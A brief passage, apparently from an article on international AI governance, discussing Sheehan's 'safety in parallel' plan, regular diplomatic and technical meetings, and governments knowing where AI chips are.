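Under this plan a binding agreement would be "a bonus", so Sheehan agrees with the skeptics that it should not be the immediate goal. But the plan still needs diplomats and technical experts to meet regularly, and a government convinced that coordination was impossible would have little reason to provide them. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. To do that, they would still need to know where the chips were.
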